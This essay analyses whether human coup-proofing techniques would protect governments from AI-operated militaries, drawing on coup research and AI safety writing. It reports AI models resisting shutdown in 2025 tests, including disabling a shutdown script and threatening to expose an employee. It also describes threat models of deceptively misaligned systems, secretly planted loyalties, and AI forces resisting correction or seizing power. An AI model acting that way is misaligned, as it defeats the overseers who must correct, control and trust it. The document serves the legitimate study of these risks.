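# Coup-Proofing Techniques and AI-Operated Militaries

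## Coups, coup-proofing and AI-operated forces

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to unseat those who govern. Coup-proofing is what a government does to make its own forces less likely to attempt a coup, and less likely to succeed if they do. Governments commonly use four techniques. Loyalty vetting selects, checks and removes members of a force based on their expected loyalty. Counterbalancing divides armed power among forces that answer to the government separately, so that one can resist another. A separate chain of command adds a second line of authority or reporting alongside the ordinary military one. Munitions control withholds ammunition, fuel or the means to fire from a unit until someone else releases them.

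All four techniques were developed for human soldiers. If AI systems come to make most of the decisions to move and fire, a government will still face the old problem that the force protecting it could also remove it, but in an unfamiliar form. Political scientists have studied this problem in human armies for decades, but few authors have asked which of the techniques would still work on machines. Most answers must therefore be inferred from the evidence on human armies and from a small literature on AI and coups.

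### What counts as a coup, and how often coups happen

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier lists and found that their compilers disagreed about who can carry out a coup and by what means. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and visible move to take power from the chief executive by people inside the state, whether soldiers, members of the security services or civilian officials. The attempt need not be violent. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots as a pretext for repression. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

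Under these rules, Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became rarer. The success rate is similar in later versions of the dataset. Zhu's doctoral dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses the data up to 2024 and reports 491 attempts and 245 successes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total at more than 490. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP 2026) examines successful or attempted coups in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin during 2025. The newest entry on Powell and Thyne's updates page is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, with a warning that substantial revisions will follow within weeks.

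A looser definition gives much larger numbers, so anyone who quotes a base rate should name its source. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies.

The success rate of about one half covers only coups that somebody thought worth trying, so it does not mean that any given plot has an even chance. Zhu points out that the 491 attempts amount to only about 4% of country-years since 1950, and that plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death. Plotters therefore tend to act when they expect to win.

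Designers of safeguards therefore have two tasks, preventing coup attempts and defeating them. The tasks overlap, since a guard force that would plainly crush a coup also discourages one. Coup data count defeated coups as failures but don't include coups that officers considered and dropped. In Zhu's table, Venezuela has thirteen attempts and no successes, so it has a good record of defeating coups but a poor one of preventing them.

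The definition also excludes self-coups, which matter a great deal for AI-operated forces. In a self-coup, a sitting leader uses illegal means to stay in office or to take over other branches of government. Powell and Thyne removed 52 candidate events because the chief executive carried out the seizure. Zhu separately collects a related group of cases, in which leaders refused to hand over power when their mandate required it, and finds 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 (79%) succeeded. For the purpose of designing safeguards, an army that helps a president shut down the legislature has turned on the legitimate government, just like one that arrests the president.

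### How three regimes protected themselves

In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set out to explain why Saddam Hussein was still in power years after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, even though many observers had expected Iraqi officers to overthrow him. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but then Hafez al-Asad took power and kept it. Quinlivan compared these two regimes with the Saudi monarchy and found five elements in common: special loyalties, parallel militaries, several security agencies that watch one another, technical expertise in the regular army, and the money to pay for the rest.

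Special loyalties are ties of family, tribe or sect. Saddam Hussein used Baath Party files, which recorded each member's tribal associations, to place trusted men in key posts and move doubtful ones away from them. He also married two of his daughters to important officials. The size of the favored group limits this method. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 12% of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man between 20 and 39 joined the security forces, they would supply 13.7 members for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, and forcible control of a population in conflict may take as many as 20. A committed minority can therefore come close to policing a country. Filling an army is harder, because a unit of 10,000 soldiers would require a community of more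 than 70,000 even if every man of the right age served. Regimes respond by reserving the posts that matter most in a coup for trusted people and recruiting more widely for the rest.

A parallel military is a second army that protects the regime against the regular one. It can be smaller than the regular army and does not have to win a civil war, but on Quinlivan's account it must be able to engage any disloyal units near the points that a plotter has to capture. It needs the same kind of military equipment as the army, or officers will disregard it. It should report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry, and its members have to believe that they can face the regular army.

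Saudi Arabia relied heavily on where it stationed its forces to prevent coups. Under plans drawn up in the 1970s, the regular army went to bases along the borders and invasion routes, while key garrisons of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes with old ties to the monarchy, stood between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from roughly one brigade in 1980 to twenty-eight brigades late in the war with Iran, too many for the regime to staff from Saddam Hussein's home town of Tikrit and its surroundings. After 1991 the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

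Syria is the most instructive case because the threat came from a counterweight, a force kept outside the regular command to resist it. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard, and the two sides tested each other's will for about a month from late February 1984. During the standoff, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly ordered their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rifaat gave way after meeting his brother face to face. Dividing the armed forces gave Asad time, but the deadlock ended because soldiers obeyed their sheikhs and the brothers talked, and neither has an obvious counterpart among machines.

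Iraq's experience with a single security agency shows most clearly why regimes keep several. In June 1973 the Baath Party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the regime despite poor organisation and little political support, because no other agency was watching him. Iraq then created more agencies with overlapping duties. One of them, the Military Security Service, had about 5,000 members, enough to place agents in every formation of the army. In Syria several security chiefs had direct access to the president, so no single chief could control what he heard.

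Quinlivan argues that military expertise helps prevent coups, although one might expect a better-trained officer to be a more dangerous plotter. A trained officer who sees a guard force near the palace assumes that he may have to defeat it, and works out that he needs several times its strength. He would have to bring more units into the plot, which means more messages between conspirators, and each message gives the security services a chance to discover them. Many officers who work this out will decide not to attempt a coup.

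Coup-proofing depends on money. Oil revenue let Saudi Arabia and Iraq maintain duplicate forces, pay higher wages in the favoured ones, and fund subsidies that kept whole groups loyal to the ruler.

Quinlivan's study explains how a parallel army can stop a coup, but it cannot show how much one lowers the risk. He chose three regimes that had survived, took their survival as the main sign that coup-proofing worked, and did not compare them with regimes that took the same steps and fell. Coup-proofing also reduced the regimes' fighting power. Quinlivan says little about munitions control. His closest example is the Saudi practice of restricting fuel for training flights, which shortens the distance an aircraft can cover.

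### What an AI-operated force would be

In an AI-operated force, AI systems make most of the decisions to move and fire. Human commanders may still give the force missions, but no soldier relays their orders or fires the weapons.

Much military AI leaves the decision to fire with people. Some systems sort intelligence or propose plans, which officers can act on or ignore. Others select targets, and a person approves or rejects each strike. Software makes the decision to fire only when a weapon can engage without that approval. A force made up of such weapons would also need machines that move, resupply and coordinate without people, because a plotter would have little use for drones that people refused to refuel.

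These distinctions matter because every human approval is also an opportunity to refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, is the fullest treatment of the subject so far. It describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. That check survives where AI only advises, although a plotter can attack it indirectly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an advisory system on which most of the military relies and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already complete, so loyal soldiers stand aside. Such a coup still depends on what people believe and decide, so safeguards designed for people still apply. There is less room for refusal when AI selects targets, because the person who approves a strike sees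 largely what the software presents. Even so, a plotter would need many approvals to seize a capital this way, and the people giving them might notice where the targets were.

Armed forces were not fully automated when Forethought wrote in April 2025. It described military AI at the time as designed exclusively to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for staying within the law. It also judged that existing systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. AI can change a lot in eighteen months, so that judgement needs checking before it is applied to a particular force in late 2026. This means establishing, for each system in service, who approves movement, who approves fire, and what the system does when it loses contact with them.

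A government should consider the coup risk from AI-operated forces before its whole army is autonomous. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The Saudi and Syrian cases suggest that the same applies to defending against a coup, because what counted was the strength available near the capital. A government could therefore be exposed even if only 5% of its army is automated, if that 5% guards the parliament.

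Automation also makes the historical record less reassuring for stable countries. Established democracies rarely see military coups, according to Forethought, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. But plotters needed human accomplices in all of the 457 attempts, so the base rate gives little guidance about a world in which they might not need them.

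### Three ways such a force could turn

An AI-operated force could turn against its government because its own aims are misaligned, because someone planted a hidden loyalty in it, or because it obeys a commander's unlawful order. These cases differ in who wants the takeover and in whether the system is working as its buyers intended.

An AI system can acquire misaligned aims by accident, when training leaves it with a tendency to pursue outcomes that its developers never chose. "Aims" here means only that tendency and implies nothing about feelings. The dangerous variety is deceptive misalignment, in which the system behaves well during testing and differently once it has the means to do otherwise. Such a system could seize power without any human plotter. Forethought discusses this possibility only briefly, and in its scenario a human still acts first. Someone stages a coup with AI systems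 that he wrongly believes to be obedient, and the coup may hold until the systems take power from him. Forethought adds that openly misaligned systems would attract fewer plotters, because plotters would not want an army that visibly disobeys them.

Forethought's report is mainly concerned with human plotters. It names the leaders of AI companies and projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely, and it treats both hidden loyalties in AI systems and unlawful orders as tools they could use.

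A hidden loyalty is a system's disposition, concealed from its overseers, to serve someone other than its declared principal. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and thinks the chief executive of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. In its scenario, the executive first replaces human engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He has them build the next generation with a concealed loyalty to him, and that generation builds its successors in the same way. Eventually a descendant reaches the army inside a drone or a command network, passes the army's security tests, and waits. Inspecting a weapon at purchase may be too late, because the systems that helped design it could also be compromised by then.

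As evidence that an AI system could hide a planted loyalty, Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI models that researchers deliberately trained to hide a goal until a set condition appears. It concedes that deception of this kind was basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that planting a loyalty unnoticed in a prominent system would have been very difficult because of the technical work involved. It worries that this will become easier, because automated research removes the engineers who might have noticed, and a company with a large technical lead could hide things that weaker auditors cannot find. Detection will improve too, and Forethought does not claim to know whether concealment or detection will prevail. These arguments and scenarios concern systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and no one has observed a military AI system with a planted loyalty of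 this kind in a real coup.

An AI-operated force can obey an unlawful order even if it has no defect and nothing about its design is secret. Forethought imagines a crisis in which an army buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots' behaviour will follow the head of state. The report uses the term "singular loyalty" for an AI workforce that answers to one person or a small group. Such a workforce removes a limit that Quinlivan found in Syria, where Asad could draw on only so many Alawites, because a ruler can copy an obedient program as often as he can build hardware to run it on.

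The obvious remedy is to design military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but Forethought acknowledges that this is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities disagree about what the law requires, and a system in the field may lack the facts to judge whether an order is legal. A commander could also use AI to draft a justification designed to get past the refusal. Armies may not want weapons that might refuse officers' orders, especially in wartime.

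The same report describes two further routes that only partly fit this scheme. A hacker who takes control of military systems gets the same obedience as a lawful commander by counterfeiting the commander's authority. A group that secretly builds a private robot army does not need to turn an existing force against the government. Coup-proofing techniques apply much more to hacking than to a secret build-up, because a government can vet, divide or disarm a force only if it knows the force exists.

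### Why one safeguard may not cover the others

A safeguard against one route to a coup can make another route easier, so no single property, such as loyalty or reliability, is enough to make an AI-operated force safe. If developers succeed in training a force to obey its commander without exception, they greatly reduce the risk from misaligned aims, but they also give the commander a force that will carry out a self-coup if ordered. Letting the force refuse orders it judges unlawful helps protect against the commander. But if the system has misaligned aims or a hidden loyalty, it can use the same latitude as cover, because a refusal on invented legal grounds looks much like a refusal on real ones.

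Inspection has a similar gap. An alignment audit investigates an AI model for hidden objectives or loyalties. If a force is openly built to obey the president, that loyalty isn't hidden, so the force could pass even a flawless audit and still close parliament if the president ordered it.

Splitting authority so that several officials must approve a major movement of forces makes it harder for one of them to order a coup, but it doesn't stop systems that move without an order. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, which limits what one dishonest company can plant in the systems. However, every supplier's machines may still take commands from the same office, and suppliers that train their systems by similar methods may pass on similar faults. Those faults could cause what engineers call common-cause failure, in which several safeguards or units fail together because they share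 a flaw.

Physical restraints such as munitions control work even if the threat has been misdiagnosed, because a weapon without ammunition cannot fire. But they offer no protection if the official who releases the ammunition is also the one who gives the unlawful order, and the same is true if the ammunition is released by software with a planted loyalty.

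## Why soldiers join or resist a coup

The leader of a coup directly commands only a small part of the army. Everyone else has to decide, often within hours, whether to join him, fight him or stay in barracks. Coup-proofing tries to shape that decision in advance by changing what members of a force want, what they know about one another, or what they are physically able to do. Extra pay for a guard unit changes what its officers want. Iraq placed agents in every formation, so a colonel who sounded out a colleague about a plot could not tell whether the colleague was an informer. Saudi limits on training fuel restricted how far pilots could fly.

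Whether a coup-proofing technique would work on an AI-operated force depends on how the technique works. One that appeals to soldiers' motives requires an AI system that wants something the government can give or withhold. One that exploits soldiers' uncertainty about one another requires AI units that are also unsure of one another. Physical restraints require neither, but they still depend on who controls them. Some techniques work in more than one way. For example, a guard force near the palace can both defeat a coup and deter officers from attempting one. If machines replace those officers, the guard force can still fight, but it may no longer deter anyone.

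### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers caught up in a coup back the side they expect to win. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and his own dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. His case studies cover seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

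*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes two older views that Singh argues against. One, associated with the strategist Edward Luttwak, treats a coup as a small battle that the faster, better informed and more skilful side wins. Singh objects that both sides belong to the same country and hope to govern it, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the side that starts to lose usually surrenders or flees. The other view treats a coup as a violent election in which officers choose the side they think is right. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards the likelier winner.

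Singh's alternative is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. He uses a version called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Either outing is stable, because once each knows where the other is going, neither wants to go elsewhere alone. Officers may likewise disagree about who should govern, but each would rather stand with the rest of the army than alone on the side he prefers. The same army, with the same pay and grievances, can therefore unite behind either the government or the plotters.

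Concern for subordinates also helps explain why coups are rarely bloody. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, reports that the officers Singh studied were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause and reluctant to fire on fellow troops. That reluctance can lead plotters to give up when the coup falters, or loyal commanders to stand aside when the plotters seem to be winning. A commander of unmanned units risks no subordinates' lives, so he has less reason to give way on either side.

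### How plotters make success look certain

If officers act on their expectations, a plotter has to control those expectations. Singh calls this "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook, it means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which becomes true if enough of them believe it and join.

Plotters seize radio stations for this purpose, and Singh argues that what they broadcast matters as much as control of the transmitter. In Singh's view, they should announce that they have already won and that the important commanders support them, rather than waste the broadcast on the government's crimes. Each officer who hears a broadcast also knows that the others have heard it, which is not true of a private telephone call. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces that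 part of Singh's argument to the work of Michael Chwe. Singh thinks Hugo Chávez's attempt against the Pérez government in Venezuela failed, despite wide support, because the plotters garbled their message.

Governments and their allies can use the same method. In August 1991 the Soviet junta had much stronger forces than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit generals whose troops were deserting them. The junta came to doubt that its soldiers would obey, cancelled its attack on the parliament and soon collapsed.

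### Success rates by rank

Singh sorts coups by the rank of their leaders. Coups from the top are usually led by generals. Those from the middle are led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and those from the bottom by captains, junior officers and enlisted soldiers. He finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed, and attributes this to the connections and authority that let senior officers control what everyone else hears. Orbach gives the example of a society of mid-ranking officers in 1930s Japan that abandoned two plots after senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist.

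*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It separates elite officers, who belong to the political leadership as well as the army, from combat officers, who are outside the political leadership. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. These groups do not match rank exactly, since 49 combat-officer coups had a general among the plotters. The paper counts the Egyptian coup of 1952, led by Colonel Nasser, as a combat-officer coup even though General Naguib took part. It counts Nasser's move against Naguib in 1954 as an elite coup because Nasser by then sat in the ruling junta.

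The gap counts against the view of coups as battles, because the officers who directly command fighting units mostly fall in the group that usually loses. But it does not prove that information decides the outcome. Elite officers can often get physically close to the ruler, and *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) found that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. Elite officers may also wait for better odds before they act.

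### Coups the theory explains poorly

Orbach accepts that coordination matters but disputes Singh's claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, assurances that the whole army had joined swayed many German officers at first, but stopped working once it became clear that Hitler had survived. Both sides assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow a coup while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Even officers who sympathised with the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and the coup was over within days.

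In 2016, Turkey's plotters did roughly what Singh would have advised. They occupied television stations and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan was free and addressed the country using an aide's telephone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that no single broadcast can decide the outcome in a country with many channels and social media. Rabinowitz uses Singh's own material to raise a different problem. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the message and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

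Singh's choice of cases weakens the evidence that his theory applies generally. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana, and his dataset begins in 1950, which leaves out the European, Chinese and Japanese coups of the preceding decades. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) adds that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from countries where a coup violates everything people consider legitimate.

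Coordination can still explain some of these cases, because ideology can affect what officers expect as well as what they want. McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, examine the coup in Niger in July 2023, which began when the head of the Presidential Guard and 350 of his men blockaded the president's palace. That night, commanders from across the security forces announced a coup on television instead of ending the blockade. McCullough and Sandor say that coordination alone does not explain this. The leaders presented the coup as a way to correct the government's strategy against insurgents and remove French troops, and soldiers came to believe that everyone else would support it. The message changed what soldiers expected of one another, but only because its content was popular. Coordination has more trouble explaining the officers who stayed loyal in Ghana in 1967, since they resisted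 a coup that seemed to be winning.

### The choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows how these influences combine. Give the choice to stay loyal a value of 0. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds, W what a member gains by joining a successful coup, and L what he loses by joining a failed one. He joins if

pW − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(W + L).

If a soldier gains W = 1 when a coup succeeds and loses L = 4 when it fails, he joins only if he thinks it has more than an 80% chance of success. If he would lose nothing from a failed coup (L = 0), any chance of success is enough.

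Joining a coup is a coordination game because p, the chance of success, depends on how many others join. Suppose each of ten battalion commanders will join if he puts p at 0.8 or higher, and estimates p as the share of the ten he expects to join. A commander who expects nine to join will join, and one who expects seven will stay loyal. A broadcast that raises everyone's estimate from seven to nine can therefore bring the commanders into the coup without changing their pay or political opinions.

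However, loyalty is rarely worth exactly 0. A loyal officer keeps his pay and privileges if the government survives (R), and may be purged if the coup succeeds (P). He may also have reasons not to join that hold whatever the outcome, such as belief in the constitution or kinship with the ruler (D, for duty). With these terms included, he joins if p > (L + R + D)/(W + L + R + P).

| Situation | Values | Chance of success needed to join |
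|---|---|---|
| Starting case | W = 1, L = 4 | 0.80 |
| No punishment for failure | L = 0 | any chance above 0 |
| A larger prize | W = 4 | 0.50 |
| Good pay for loyal officers | R = 2 | 0.86 |
| Plotters will purge loyal officers | P = 3 | 0.50 |
| Strong sense of duty | D = 1 | never joins |

Each row changes only the values it lists. Increasing the officer's pay raises the threshold slightly in this example, because the officer already had a lot to lose. Luttwak, in the preface to the 2016 edition of *Coup d'État*, argues that the difference in salary between a colonel and a president is negligible compared with the risk of a coup. Corruption changes the calculation by adding vast wealth to the prize. A government that steals on a large scale makes its office more worth seizing, and may have to spend more on its officers to offset this.

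Fear can also help the plotters. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup as a coordination problem among elites in which the winners purge the losers. Undecided officers then hurry to join instead of waiting for others to take the risk. A reputation for savagery therefore helps the plotters, until officers fear the junta too much to want to join it. According to Capozza, terror by the government protects a regime if it is selective but topples it if it is indiscriminate. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a ruler who punishes loyal officers as well as plotters makes loyalty worth less than 0, so officers will join a coup at worse odds.

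Capozza argues that because plotters choose their moment, the success rate of coups reflects the odds they demand more than the strength of the regimes they attack. In the simple formula, a success rate of one half would then mean that the loss from failure (L) and the gain from success (W) are about equal. For Albrecht and colleagues' figures, the formula gives elite officers a loss about 3.2 times their gain, and combat officers a loss about 0.4 times theirs. These values are rough because they assume that plotters judge their chances correctly. They help explain the gap in success rates between the groups, since an officer already in government has less to gain and more to lose, and can be expected to wait for better odds. This caution could account for some of the advantage that Singh attributes to senior officers' control of information.

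The row for duty differs from the others because an officer whose sense of duty outweighs the whole prize stays loyal even if he is certain the coup will succeed. Neither a broadcast claiming victory nor a bribe as large as the prize will change his mind. The loyal officers in Ghana in 1967 may have been like this. A few such officers in the right units can defeat a plan that depends on everyone joining the side that seems to be winning.

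### What the terms mean for an AI system

Whether this calculation applies to an AI-operated force depends on how the force comes to turn against the government. A system that obeys its commander makes no choice about joining him, so neither rewards nor doubts affect it. A system with a hidden loyalty gains whatever its sponsor gains, and the government has no obvious way to offer it more than the sponsor does. The calculation best fits a system with misaligned aims, if it weighs outcomes at all, but the values it places on them may be nothing like a soldier's.

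Punishment is the most doubtful term. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents of prison or execution are shutdown, deletion and retraining. A system could count these as losses because they would stop it from pursuing its current aims. Researchers have tested how language models respond to the prospect, mostly in staged programming or office tasks. In tests published in 2025, some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Others threatened to reveal an employee's secret after learning from planted emails that a company meant to replace them. Many models accepted shutdown, and small changes in the instructions changed the results considerably. An explicit order to allow the shutdown reduced resistance but did not always end it.

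Nobody knows what produced this behaviour. A model may treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task, or it may imitate stories about machines that resist being switched off. Neither explanation requires a lasting wish to survive, and under either one a government can't rely on any particular value of L. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task may not resist at all once the task is done.

Even if shutdown is a real loss to an AI system, the threat of it can backfire. Armed forces replace software routinely, so a loyal system may expect to be shut down too. If its expected loss from staying loyal is S, it joins the coup when p > (L − S)/(W + L). With W = 1 and L = 4, an S of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4. If loyal and disloyal systems face the same shutdown, the threshold falls to 0 and the threat has no deterrent effect. Punishing both alike is the same mistake as indiscriminate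 terror in Capozza's model. To deter AI systems this way, a government would have to treat loyal ones visibly better, which requires knowing what better treatment means to them.

Governments can use pay and privileges, such as a salary, a pension or a villa, to attract officers because they know roughly what people want. It is harder to know what, if anything, an AI system wants. It might want computing time, money to spend on its aims, or a guarantee against modification. Or it might want something that no government could grant, or nothing that lasts beyond the present task. Its own statements about this are weak evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

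Doubt about whether others will join a coup is likely to shrink when many units run the same model. A human officer has to guess what his colleagues will do, but two copies of one model will tend to reach the same decision when given the same information. A sufficiently capable copy could also predict the others by considering what it would do itself. Suppose a coup needs eight of ten units, and each unit has an even chance of joining. If the units decide independently, eight or more will join about 5% of the time. If they are perfect copies that always decide alike, all ten will join half the time. The coup is then about nine times likelier to get enough support, even though each unit is no likelier to join.

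Real copies would not be perfectly alike, because they receive different orders and sensor readings, their outputs usually contain some randomness, and later training may have changed some of them. A copy may also be unable to tell whether a message comes from another copy, or whether an opportunity to turn against the government is a test, and limits on communication can add to that uncertainty. Similarity also helps the government, because what an inspector learns from one copy applies to many others, as long as the inspection reproduces the conditions in which they would turn.

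The people behind an AI-assisted coup still weigh its risks and rewards. A general who plans one still faces prison if it fails, and the government can still reward him for staying loyal. But with an obedient AI force, he no longer has to persuade ten battalion commanders, each of whom might refuse or inform on him. This can raise his estimate of the chance of success (p) enough for him to attempt a coup he would not have risked if he needed their help.

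### Offering AI systems a deal

Some writers on AI safety have proposed that developers or governments offer AI systems rewards for revealing misaligned aims, working honestly or not resisting correction. The developers or governments would promise to store a system instead of deleting it, give it computing time later, or set money aside for purposes it chooses. They could make similar offers to systems that inform on other AI systems. Such offers resemble an amnesty, or the subsidies that oil-rich rulers used to keep whole groups loyal.

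A deal is most likely to work with a system that expects to lose. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, gives itself a 10% chance and loses nothing by failing. Attempting a takeover is then worth 10 to it, so it would do better to accept a certain reward worth more than 10. If its chance rises to 90%, the reward must be worth more than 90. Deals would therefore be easiest to offer while AI systems are weak and hardest to offer when a government most needs them.

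The more serious objection is that nobody can yet verify an AI system's motives. A government cannot tell whether a system values the reward it is offered, or whether it will keep its side of the deal after accepting. A system with a hidden loyalty could accept every offer while waiting for a chance to act on that loyalty. Offers might also encourage a system to falsely claim misaligned aims to get a reward.

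The promise also has to be credible to the AI system. A soldier granted amnesty can sometimes appeal to a court or the public, but an AI system has no such protection, and its owners can alter its memory or inputs. Researchers also regularly deceive models in tests, so a capable model has reason to doubt a real offer. A developer could partly address this by publishing its commitments, keeping them consistently and placing money with an independent trustee. These steps might make a cooperative system more forthcoming, but they do not justify giving it weapons that its overseers would otherwise withhold.

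### Shulman on coups with automated forces

In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, discussed how a democracy could rely on machines for its defence. He says coups are rare in democracies because competing factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them, partly since the losers of an election don't expect the winners to mistreat them. Countries also cultivate civilian control of the military and keep its leadership out of politics. Like Forethought, he worries that AI could suddenly replace many of the people who would have refused to join a coup.

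Shulman proposes building an equivalent of civilian control into the AI systems themselves. Developers would give them motives that rule out taking part in a coup, and others would audit the systems to confirm this. In the terms used above, the proposal tries to make D so large that no prize or prospect of success matters. It avoids having to find a suitable reward, but it requires the same ability to verify motives that deals lack. Shulman acknowledges this requirement and wants AI alignment problems solved as well as better institutions.

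A ruling party that chose the systems' motives alone could build a force loyal to itself, so he also proposes that rival factions audit the systems jointly and approve their principles by a large supermajority. He compares this with the United States Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main parties because neither would trust a regulator chosen by the other. Courts would need to review violations very quickly. He suggests that countries might hold elections more often if technology starts changing much faster, though he expects great resistance to reforms on this scale.

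Shulman and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agree that such systems must reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are obliged to do, instead of obeying whoever commands them. Shulman also considers a constitutional crisis the hard case. In Latin America, presidents and congresses have repeatedly made rival claims to authority while the supreme court was divided or took a side, and the army ended up choosing between them. He wants AI systems to help people work through such cases before anyone has to rely on the answer.

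Shulman also argues that the machines would have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because a plotter could otherwise get around their refusal to follow orders. This is the riskiest part of his proposal, because reprogramming is also how a government would correct a system with misaligned aims. Such a system could resist correction on the same invented legal grounds that it might use to refuse an order. Someone outside the system would have to be able to establish which changes are authorised, and the government would need a way to disable the force without the system's agreement.

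Shulman said the issue received little attention because it hardly applied to the AI of the time, which could not operate or maintain automated tanks and aircraft. He saw the case for keeping humans in control of weapons, but doubted that human control would last in a world with thousands or millions of robots for every person. Armed forces without AI would be close to disarmed there, and a ban would hold only if someone could stop every attempt to break it.

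## Vetting for loyalty

Before giving orders to an AI-operated force, a government has to vet it by choosing a model, finding out how the developers made it, and making sure the weapons run only that model. Vetting human officers relies heavily on their relatives and past, and a model has neither. However, an inspector can copy a model, test it thousands of times and examine its internal workings, none of which is possible with a human officer.

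### How regimes choose whom to trust

Rulers usually start with people they already know. About sixty men helped Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, recapture his family's seat in Riyadh. According to Quinlivan, he later married into defeated families, sometimes to the bereaved relatives of his opponents, which let him keep watch on his enemies. After the Baath Party seized power in Syria in 1963, young men from minority communities entered the military academy through friendship, family or, in the words of a party document, "sometimes mere personal acquaintance". Such a recommendation takes little effort to get and is still some evidence of loyalty, since a man who vouches for his cousin can expect trouble if the cousin joins a plot.

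Iraq supplemented the party's files on tribal ties with census records. Local security offices received the completed forms of the 1987 census, with directions to keep them as a regular source of information. Anyone who failed to register for that census faced the death penalty. Iraq used these files to check people's backgrounds and relied on informers, including agents in every army formation, to report their current activities.

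Iraq's Baath leadership opposed tribalism after 1968. In 1976 it banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or home town, because it was embarrassed by how many of its members came from Tikrit. By 1982, however, it was recruiting from selected tribes for the Republican Guard, and after 1991 sheikhs swore allegiance on behalf of their whole tribes. Such oaths spare a regime from vetting thousands of recruits one by one, but a sheikh who changes sides may take his tribe with him.

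In Syria, officers purged one another group by group. Kurds lost their place after a coup in 1954, and Sunnis after the Baath coup of 1963. A failed Druze coup attempt ended Druze influence in the officer corps, and by 1970 Alawites held nearly all the principal posts. That year Hafez al-Asad took sole power by forcing out Salah al-Jadid, a fellow Alawite general. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's own sons-in-law defected. Kinship may make betrayal less likely, but it did not guarantee loyalty in either regime.

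### What ethnic recruitment and purges achieve

Changing who serves in an army can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. In *When Soldiers Rebel* (2018), a study of African states after independence, the political scientist Kristen Harkness found that leaders who tried to build an army from their own ethnic group, or dismantle one that a predecessor had built, met violent resistance from officers who stood to lose from the change. The Druze coup attempt in Syria fits this pattern.

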